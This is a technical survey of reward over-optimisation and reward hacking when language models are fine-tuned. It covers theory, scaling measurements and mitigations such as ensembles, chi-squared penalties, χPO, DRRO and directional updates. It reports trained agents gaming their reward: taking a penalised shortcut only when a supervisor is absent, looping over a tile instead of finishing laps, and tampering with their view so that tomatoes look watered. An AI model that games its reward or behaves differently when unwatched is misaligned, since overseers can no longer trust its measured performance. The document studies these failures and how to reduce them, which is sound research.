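Suppose the designers know only that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a move from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ would lower at least one of the possible true rewards exactly when

$$\frac{J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi'} - \eta^{\pi} \rVert} < \sin\theta \; \lVert \hat r \rVert,$$

where $J$ is the expected total proxy reward and $\lVert \hat r \rVert$ is the length of the proxy after removing any part that no policy can affect. Their rule is to stop before the first such move. If the policy follows the path of steepest ascent, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases, and the rule then picks the policy on the path with the best worst case.

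In the example, the threshold is $0.8 \times 2.24 = 1.79$. The proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit along the first stretch of the path and by 1 along the second, so the rule stops at the boundary, where the true reward is highest. But $0.2x + 1.1y$ is at the same angle from the proxy, and if it were the true reward, continuing to the corner would raise it from 1.03 to 1.30. The designers cannot tell which reward is the true one, so they have to give up this gain.

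In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also reduced the true reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type of environment. The median loss was close to zero in the problems with random transitions and above 40% on the cliff grids. Among the runs in which the true reward would have fallen, a rough linear fit suggests that the rule had a net benefit only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and the best policy.

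The rule is hard to transfer to a language model. For a single prompt, the cosine of the angle between the two rewards is their correlation over all possible responses, counted equally. Nearly all possible strings are gibberish, so a proxy that only separated gibberish from language could have a small angle and still give the wrong scores to the answers that people compare.

### Language models in gridworlds

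*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small tasks that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. A language model reads the grid as text and chooses a direction at each step. In five of the tasks, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers intended.

Some models showed a gap between observed and hidden reward before any training on the tasks. In one task, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead tamper with its view so that they all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward there and 3.4 of hidden reward. A model could also earn a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, because it wrongly treated the tile that interrupts it as an item to collect.

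Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two of their four training tasks have a flawed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a penalty tile. It loses reward points for this only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can earn points without completing laps by stepping back and forth over one tile.

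| Task and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50 | about 25 | −56 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | about 40 | −62.5 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | about 22 | −23 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | about 22 | −29 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that optimising the reward fails to improve hidden performance and can degrade it. In all four comparisons, though, the hidden score ended well above its starting value, which was close to the worst possible. This is reward hacking without over-optimisation. (The 14B runs on these two tasks stopped before they had fully converged.)

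The gap appeared at every model size, and none of the changes to training removed it. The team tried assigning credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes, and showing the model its last ten moves instead of its last two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A small entropy bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. Telling an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the aim was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so part of its failure came from not knowing the task. It still did worse than the Thinking version, which scored 48 without being told.

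Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the trained models never find the safe route. Results on a third task, Island Navigation, fit this explanation. The observed and hidden rewards coincide there, yet most models learned to walk into the water, though one 14B run found the goal. Walking into the water ends the episode early, which loses fewer points than wandering.

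Poor exploration explains the results less well in the two flawed tasks. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 points of observed reward by completing nearly perfect laps. The trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth, so discovering the laps would have gained them only about 2 points. In Absent Supervisor, the safe route earns less than the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away, so better exploration would not remove the incentive to take the shortcut.

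Toy problems are good for testing a mechanism because we can compute the optimum and see which step of an argument fails. Kim and colleagues used clusters of points this way to study image samplers. One well-chosen example can also refute a general claim. But the experimenters choose the reward errors in toy problems, so we can't use them to learn how often learned reward models make harmful errors.

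### The first measured curves

Most later work starts from a measurement by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or PPO, normally without a KL penalty.

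With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the average gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several on the data. The first has the form we derived in the quadratic example, but the second has no such derivation. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the turning points.

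| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the gold reward well over the new range. For PPO, they could only fit the curve to the early part of existing runs and compare it with the later part. This is a weaker check because they had already seen those data when they chose the form.

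#### The square root at small distances

For best-of-$n$, the gain close to the base policy is approximately $a\,d$, which matches the predicted square-root law. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the PPO curve cannot be right at $d = 0$, where it is infinitely steep. They tried a version with a finite slope, but it extrapolated worse.

The proxy reward followed the law only loosely. It eventually grew almost in proportion to $d$ under both methods. But a straight line did not fit the best-of-$n$ scores well, and the team never found a satisfactory formula for them. The loose fit is not surprising, because learned reward models seldom produce normally distributed scores.

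#### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards, and $b$ fell smoothly as their size increased. For PPO, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, so the formula for the peak implies that a larger proxy makes the peak higher and moves it farther out. The peak's position depends exponentially on $1/b$, so it is very sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 403. We should therefore not use the fitted curve to locate a peak far beyond the measured range.

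More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. The comparisons had to be new, because repeating the same ones barely lowered the reward model's test loss. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Random guessing gives 0.693.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

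PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold peak. KL is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, though it is usable within a single method.

In separate runs, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. This is the early-stopping effect we saw with the training algorithms. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

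### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean scaling law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by asking how much true reward any method could gain from $M$ comparisons.

They imagine a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a valid candidate with probability $p$. Someone picks $M$ pairs without knowing the rewards and records which response in each pair is better. The base policy ignores the rewards. Any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within an average of $K$ nats of the base policy then gains at most

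$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root ceiling that we derived for normal rewards. The part with $M$ comes from counting. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses, and the data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of the responses that are both valid and compared, of which there are on average at most $2pM$. Let $Z$ be that response's lead over the mean, or zero if none of them beats the mean. For any positive $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(r_i - \mu)}$ over these responses, where $r_i$ is the true reward of response $i$. Taking expectations gives

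$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \ln(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives the bound.

The table shows the bound for $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.001$. The KL budget limits the gain up to the KL divergence in the middle column, and the data limit it above that value.

| Comparisons | KL at which the data become the limit (nats) | Largest possible gain |
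|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.9 | 1.97 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.87 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.58 |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the KL budget grow like $\ln(pM)$. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-$n$ means about ten times as many samples. Here $p$ is a stylised measure of how much comparisons on one prompt help with another. Nobody knows its value for a real dataset, so developers can use the rule to decide how much to raise the budget as they collect more comparisons, but not to set the initial budget.

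They also prove that some datasets allow a gain of the same order. Their construction compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, and its gain comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the bound when $p$ is fixed and $M$ is very large. But the construction requires $p\sqrt{2M} \ge 4$, which means at least 8 million comparisons when $p = 0.001$, so it doesn't apply to any row in the table.

The theorem predicts a plateau rather than a fall. In the construction, the proxy for each response is its expected true reward given the data, so each policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward and over-optimisation is impossible. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than $\ln(pM)$ risks over-optimisation. That is plausible for a learned reward model with systematic errors, but it does not follow from the theorem.

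#### The experiment

The experiment used a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The full dataset had 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons. $M$ was varied from 600 upwards by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts.

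For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with $n$ up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. They then fitted $c_0 + c_1 f(M)$ to ten values of $M$, trying four candidates for $f$. The table gives the share of variation that each fit explains under best-of-$n$ for the smallest proxy.

| f(M) | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
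| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Across all proxies and methods, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation without noise and 95% to 96% with it. Tilting gave almost the same results as best-of-$n$.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$. If we make these two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The difference between the two fits was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, it favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

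These fits test the height of the peak, not whether the KL divergence at the peak grows like $\ln M$, so the advice about the budget rests on the theory. The team also trained no policy and instead selected or reweighted responses that the base policy had already written.

### The predictions and the evidence

| Prediction | Evidence for it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy reward keeps rising | Gao and colleagues saw it under best-of-n and PPO | For best-of-n it is true by construction |
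| The true reward peaks and falls | Average gold reward did so in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the true reward in 19.3% of Karwowski and colleagues' cases | Çağatan and Zhao's trained models ended with a gap but no net fall |
| A better proxy moves the peak outwards | Closer proxies peaked later in Karwowski and colleagues' problems, and larger ones did so in the PPO fits | The first trend is weak, and the second relies on a fitted curve |
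| Early gains follow √KL | The best-of-n curve has this form near the base policy | The PPO curve fails there, and the proxy scores fit only loosely |

The best evidence for the second prediction in language models comes from experiments that judge answers with a gold reward model instead of people. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, such as when labelers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Their proxies and gold model also shared the GPT-3 architecture and may well have shared some errors. If a proxy and a gold model overrate the same answers, the experiment records the exploit as an improvement. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families.

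One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how this can happen. They answered it using best-of-$n$ with a small proxy.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
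| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

According to the gold model, the strongest optimisation found the best answer. Most people would have stopped at the sponge.

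## Changes to the objective that limit over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation in the tilted policy, $\pi_t \propto \pi_0\, e^{t\hat r}$, by lowering $t$, correcting $\hat r$, or replacing the exponential with a slower-growing function. We compare these remedies on the three-response example, where the ordinary response, the good one and the exploit have base probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Tilting by this proxy never brings the expected true reward above 0.49, although a policy that always gave the good response would score 1.

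### A larger penalty or an earlier stop

Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ only makes the policy stop earlier on the same path, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. The penalty does not indicate where to stop, because the turning point depends on the true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that locates the turning point from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. For best-of-$n$, it converts each proxy score to its quantile $u$ among base responses. If $Q(u)$ is the average true reward at that quantile, the expected true reward is

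$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0.$$

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds $n$ to a whole number. Suppose $Q(u) = u - \tfrac12 u^{50}$, so that quality rises until about the 94th percentile of the proxy and drops to 0.5 at the top. Then $V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{2(n+50)}$. The solution is $n = 11.25$, and best-of-11 has a true reward of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for a single sample and 0.66 for best-of-100.

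HedgeTune also tunes how strongly soft best-of-$n$, the randomised version, favours high scores. It does this by solving the same covariance condition, $\mathrm{Cov}(r, u) = 0$ under the resulting policy. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues with a proxy that was wrong only on the top 5% of responses, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-$n$ from roughly $n = 50$ onwards.

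Obtaining the true scores is the main expense. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. In their more realistic experiment, a larger reward model provided the true scores for proxies with 44 million parameters, and the data covered 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting left the base policy unchanged.

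A smaller calibration sample can miss a rare flaw entirely. HedgeTune also relies on the theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point, but this theorem fails without a further condition on $Q$. If the true reward has more than one turning point, the equation has several solutions, and some of them are minima.

### Averaging reward models

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models and so changes the reward error $e$ itself. Suppose we add to the example a second reward model that scores the ordinary and good responses correctly and gives the exploit 0.

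| Score used for tilting | Exploit's score | True reward at t = 4 | True reward as t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 2 | 0.26 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Minimum of the two | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Average of the first model and a second with the same error | 2 | 0.26 | −1 |

With the average, the good response and the exploit score the same, so the policy keeps them in their base proportions of 99 to 1, which gives the limit of 0.98. With the minimum, the exploit scores only as high as the ordinary response, so the exploit disappears. Adding a second model has no effect if it shares the first one's error.

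Averaging prevents the exploit here only because the second model scores it low enough. If that score were 0.5, the exploit's average would be 1.25, and it would still overtake the good response, though at $t \approx 18$ instead of 4.6 because its lead in reward would be a quarter as large.

However, a single model that underrates a good response is enough to make the minimum low. If the second model scored all three responses 0, the minimum would also be 0 for each, and training would have no difference in reward to learn from.

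#### The theorem and its assumption

Monteiro Paes and colleagues average $n$ reward models, which they treat as independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs. They assume that all the rewards are bounded and that, for every response, a model's expected score equals the true reward $r$. They prove that, as $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy tilted by the average approaches that of the policy tilted by $r$, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$.

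The proof starts from the earlier covariance formulas, which show that the gap is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the base policy. Averaging $n$ independent errors with mean zero divides that root-mean-square error by $\sqrt n$, so halving the bound takes four times as many models.

The constant can be very large. For the three-response example at $t = 5$, the bound on the loss was 143. If the errors had the same size but met the theorem's assumptions, bringing the bound below 1 would take more than 20,000 models. The actual loss may shrink much faster than the bound. Small errors with mean zero raise the true reward about as often as they lower it, so to first order their effects cancel, and the loss averaged over many ensembles eventually falls like $1/n$.

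Unbiased errors are a strong assumption. In the example, a model that scores the exploit 2 would have to be balanced by, say, three models that score it −2. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are more likely to share a mistake. If each model's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $n$ models has error variance

$$c\,v + \frac{(1-c)\,v}{n}.$$

At $c = 0.5$, five models reduce the root-mean-square error by 23%, and no number of models reduces it by more than 29%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover systematic bias.

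#### What experiments found

Ensembles were in use before this theorem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues credit Coste and colleagues (2023) with showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) with comparing ways to combine the scores. The Eisenstein paper is subtitled "Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking".

A more recent comparison is less favourable to ensembles. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and measured its improvement with a separate gold reward model. Ordinary PPO with a single reward model reached a peak gold gain of 1.20, compared with 0.94 for an averaged ensemble and 1.00 for a version that subtracted the models' disagreement from their average. The researchers were testing a competing method, and other ensembles or settings might do better. Still, the result shows that an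 ensemble does not reliably beat a single model.

### A chi-squared penalty

Tilting gives rare exploits so much probability because the KL penalty grows slowly. We can replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound limits how much the reward error can mislead. The new objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Write $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ for the factor by which training changes a response's probability. The objective is then

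$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left[w(y)\,\hat r(y) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(w(y)-1)^2\right],$$

where each $w(y)$ must be non-negative and their average under $\pi_0$ must be 1. At the maximum, raising any positive $w(y)$ must bring the same net benefit, so $\hat r(y) - \beta(w(y) - 1)$ is the same constant for all responses that keep some probability. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

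with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor grows linearly with the reward, and responses that score below $\lambda$ get no probability at all. With a KL penalty, the same argument has $\beta \ln w$ in place of $\beta(w-1)$, which makes $w$ exponential.

If all scores lie in a range of width $R$, the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies a response's probability is at most $1 + R/\beta$ under the chi-squared penalty, but can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL. For $R = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, these limits are 11 and 22,026. In the earlier example, the base policy gives a response once in 10,000 tries and the proxy overrates it by one point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the fine-tuned policy gives that response 69% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.11% of the time under the chi-squared penalty.

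The same $\beta$ can produce different amounts of optimisation under the two penalties, so comparing whole paths is fairer. The chi-squared path in the three-response example is as follows.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 18.8% | 0.3% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 45.5% | 0.9% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.101 | 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
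| 0.01 | 0% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The true reward peaks at 0.96, almost twice the peak under tilting. The policy still ends at the exploit when $\beta$ is small enough, so the penalty only delays over-optimisation.

The first part of the path has a simple explanation. As long as no response has reached zero probability, $w = 1 + (\hat r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r])/\beta$, and therefore

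$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(r, \hat r)}{\beta}.$$

A positive covariance under the base policy now guarantees improvement until the first response drops out, which here happens at $\beta = 0.101$. Under tilting, it guaranteed only the first small step. With a real reward model, some of the worst responses may score so far below average that they drop out early, ending the guarantee sooner.

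The chi-squared penalty also works for many heavy-tailed rewards. The objective with this penalty has a finite maximum whenever the proxy reward has finite variance under the base policy, even if the KL-penalised objective has no finite maximum.

The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it restrains rare good responses as much as rare exploits. If the one-in-10,000 response really were a point better than the others, its probability at $\beta = 0.1$ would still be only 0.11%.

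#### Preference optimisation with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to direct preference optimisation. DPO computes an implicit reward from the policy's probabilities. A chi-squared penalty alone can give several responses zero probability, and their rewards then cannot be distinguished. They therefore add a KL term, which keeps every probability positive. Up to a constant, the implicit reward becomes $\beta(w + \ln w)$ instead of DPO's $\beta \ln w$. Their method, χPO, uses this expression in the DPO loss and clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards.

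To raise a response's implicit reward by one point from its level under the base policy at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO has to make the response 22,026 times as likely, while χPO has to make it only about 8.8 times as likely. Noisy comparisons can therefore push the policy less far from the base policy under χPO.

The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the base policy *covers* the policy $\pi^*$ that we want to match. The measure of coverage is

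$$C(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

and a smaller value means better coverage. A policy that always gives one response with base probability $p$ has $C = 1/p$. With $M$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, the true reward of the trained policy falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/M}$. Matching a policy that always gives a one-in-10,000 response may thus take a thousand times as many comparisons as matching one that always gives a one-in-ten response.

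For DPO and similar methods, the corresponding guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that training might choose, even when the base policy covers $\pi^*$ well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues conclude that some over-optimisation comes from poor use of the preference data, not from a lack of information in it. They also give an example in which no $\beta$ makes DPO perform comparably to χPO.

The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the compared responses come from the base policy, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The constant in the bound grows like $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. For $R = 5$, $e^{2R}$ is about 22,026. The best $\beta$ depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which developers do not know. A default $\beta$ works for every $\pi^*$ at once, but it replaces $\sqrt{C}$ in the bound with $C$.

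#### The same penalty without training

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) later applies the same ideas to selection among finished responses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square reward error under the base policy. Best-of-$n$ makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as under the base policy, so the selected responses have a mean squared error of at most $n\varepsilon^2$ and an average absolute error of at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. More samples raise the chance of drawing a good response but also raise these bounds on the error.

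Huang, Block and colleagues prove that balancing the two effects leaves a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, whereas the best possible method has a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, which is ten times $\varepsilon$. Best-of-$n$ achieves the better rate if no response is much more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the base policy. This condition is stricter than requiring $C(\pi^*)$ to be small, because $C(\pi^*)$ is an average.

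Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples directly from the chi-squared-penalised policy. It draws $N$ responses and finds the $\lambda$ for which $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ averages 1 over them. It then draws new responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to this factor. With $R = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, it needs on average at most about 11 draws per accepted response, while sampling from the tilted policy in this way could take up to 22,026.

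For a fixed $\beta$, the loss of this method is at most of order

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \beta\, C(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the reward lost through caution, and the third is the reward lost by trusting the proxy. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ balances them and gives the best possible rate. The bound does not grow with $N$, because more samples only bring the method closer to the same target policy. In one test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

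This separates the computing budget from the strength of optimisation, but we still have to choose $\beta$, and its formula contains two unknown quantities. The table above shows the effects a poor choice can have.

### Changing the reward

#### A ceiling on the score

The simplest change is to replace $\hat r$ with $\min\{\hat r, c\}$ for some ceiling $c$. This removes heavy upper tails, so the KL-penalised objective has a maximum again. In the three-response example, a ceiling of 1 makes the exploit tie with the good response, which has the same effect as averaging with the second model. A ceiling of 1.5 only doubles the $t$ at which the exploit overtakes the good response.

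A well-placed ceiling on the score can achieve a larger gain in true reward than stopping optimisation at the turning point. In the earlier example, where average quality followed $x - x^2/4$ for a normally distributed score $x$, tilting gained at most 1 point of true reward and later lost it all. If we cap the score at 2, where quality peaks, strong optimisation brings the policy close to the base policy restricted to responses that score above 2, and the gain settles at 1.19. With a ceiling of 4, the final gain is zero. Choosing the ceiling therefore requires some knowledge of where quality stops rising. If the ceiling is too low, the capped score no longer reflects real differences among the best responses.

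Smooth squashing functions slow the growth of exploits under a KL penalty. But they keep the order of the scores, so they leave best-of-$n$ unchanged and cannot correct a wrong ranking.

#### Robust rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet start from the possibility that the proxy scores for a prompt are wrong by a total of at most $\delta$, summed over all responses. Standard *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) maximises the lowest true reward compatible with this budget. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the policy's most likely response, so the objective is

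$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \delta \max_y \pi(y).$$

This spreads probability over several responses regardless of which ones the proxy scores higher. DRO reached a peak gold gain of only 0.79 in the experiment.

The alternative, *distributionally robust regret optimisation* (DRRO), minimises the worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the reward that turns out to be true. The solution gives each response other than the top-scoring one a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives the top-scoring response the rest. A larger $\delta$ lowers the threshold, so more responses get nonzero probability.

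In practice, DRRO adds a bonus to the reward in GRPO. The bonus depends on the response's score and its current probability, and the budget grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. This version reached a peak gold gain of 1.43. A simpler version, which gave the bonus to one response in each group, reached 1.17, slightly less than PPO. Developers also need some gold scores for this method, because Wang, Liu and Blanchet used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings.

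Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that DRRO's true reward is at least as high as DRO's if the proxy ranks all responses correctly. But under that assumption, maximising the proxy alone would already find the best response. When the ranking is wrong, DRRO's exact solution can do badly. In the three-response example with $\delta = 2$, it puts 75% probability on the exploit and 25% on the good response, for a true reward of −0.5. DRO splits its probability evenly between the two and scores 0. Neither solution depends on the base policy, so the exploit's rarity under that policy does not lower its probability in either. Real training starts from the base policy, but Wang, Liu and Blanchet note that all the methods they tested can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far.

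#### Removing the features behind known exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to remove the reward error after training. They first reconstruct the reward by training a network to pick out a tuned model's response from a set of base-model responses. If the tuned model is a tilted policy, the network learns $\hat r/\beta$ up to a constant. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits the score into contributions from many separate features. The researchers flag features that contribute unusually much on known examples of hacking, which divides the reward into

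$$\hat r = \hat r_{\text{clean}} + \hat r_{\text{hack}}.$$

They can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract a multiple of the other part, or limit the other part's average. They report that the reconstructed rewards have a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones. They also report that retraining significantly reduces hacking while keeping capabilities within 3% of the original model's.

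This approach needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it cannot detect an exploit that nobody has noticed. It also depends on the tuned model being close to a tilted policy, whereas policies trained with PPO or GRPO can be far from one.

### Fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons on the tuned policy's responses reduces the reward model's error on the responses the policy now gives. In the three-response example, 1,000 pairs drawn from the base policy contain about two comparisons between the exploit and another response. At $t = 3$, the tuned policy gives the exploit 12.3% of the time, so 1,000 pairs drawn from it contain about 215 such comparisons, enough for the reward model to learn the exploit's true value.

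Huang, Zhan and colleagues cite several studies in which such *online* feedback reduced over-optimisation. They take this as evidence that the problem comes from responses that the original data did not cover. They note that collecting new feedback is expensive and often impractical.

How developers use the new reward model matters. If they restart from the base policy, only the new model's errors count. If they continue from the tuned policy and penalise departures from it, the second optimum is

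$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\hat r_1(y)}\, e^{t\hat r_2(y)},$$

which is the base policy tilted by the average of the two reward models at strength $2t$. The first model's errors stay in the exponent. In the example, a second model that correctly scores the exploit −1 brings the average to 0.5, low enough to make it harmless, but a smaller correction might not be enough.

New comparisons can correct only the errors that labelers notice. The policy may also learn a different exploit in the next round of optimisation, one that was rare in both rounds of data.

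### Restricting the direction of updates

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts how training can change the network, without altering the reward or the penalty. The method first trains the network briefly on clean, supervised examples and finds the main directions in which this changes each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along the top $K$ of these directions.

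In clean runs, the main direction of change stayed fairly stable, with a similarity of about 0.8 between steps 20 and 80. In runs with reward hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower. This is a correlation in one experimental set-up, and learning the exploit could have caused the change of direction rather than the reverse.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a deliberate loophole. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

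| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training, which favours solutions robust to small weight changes | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
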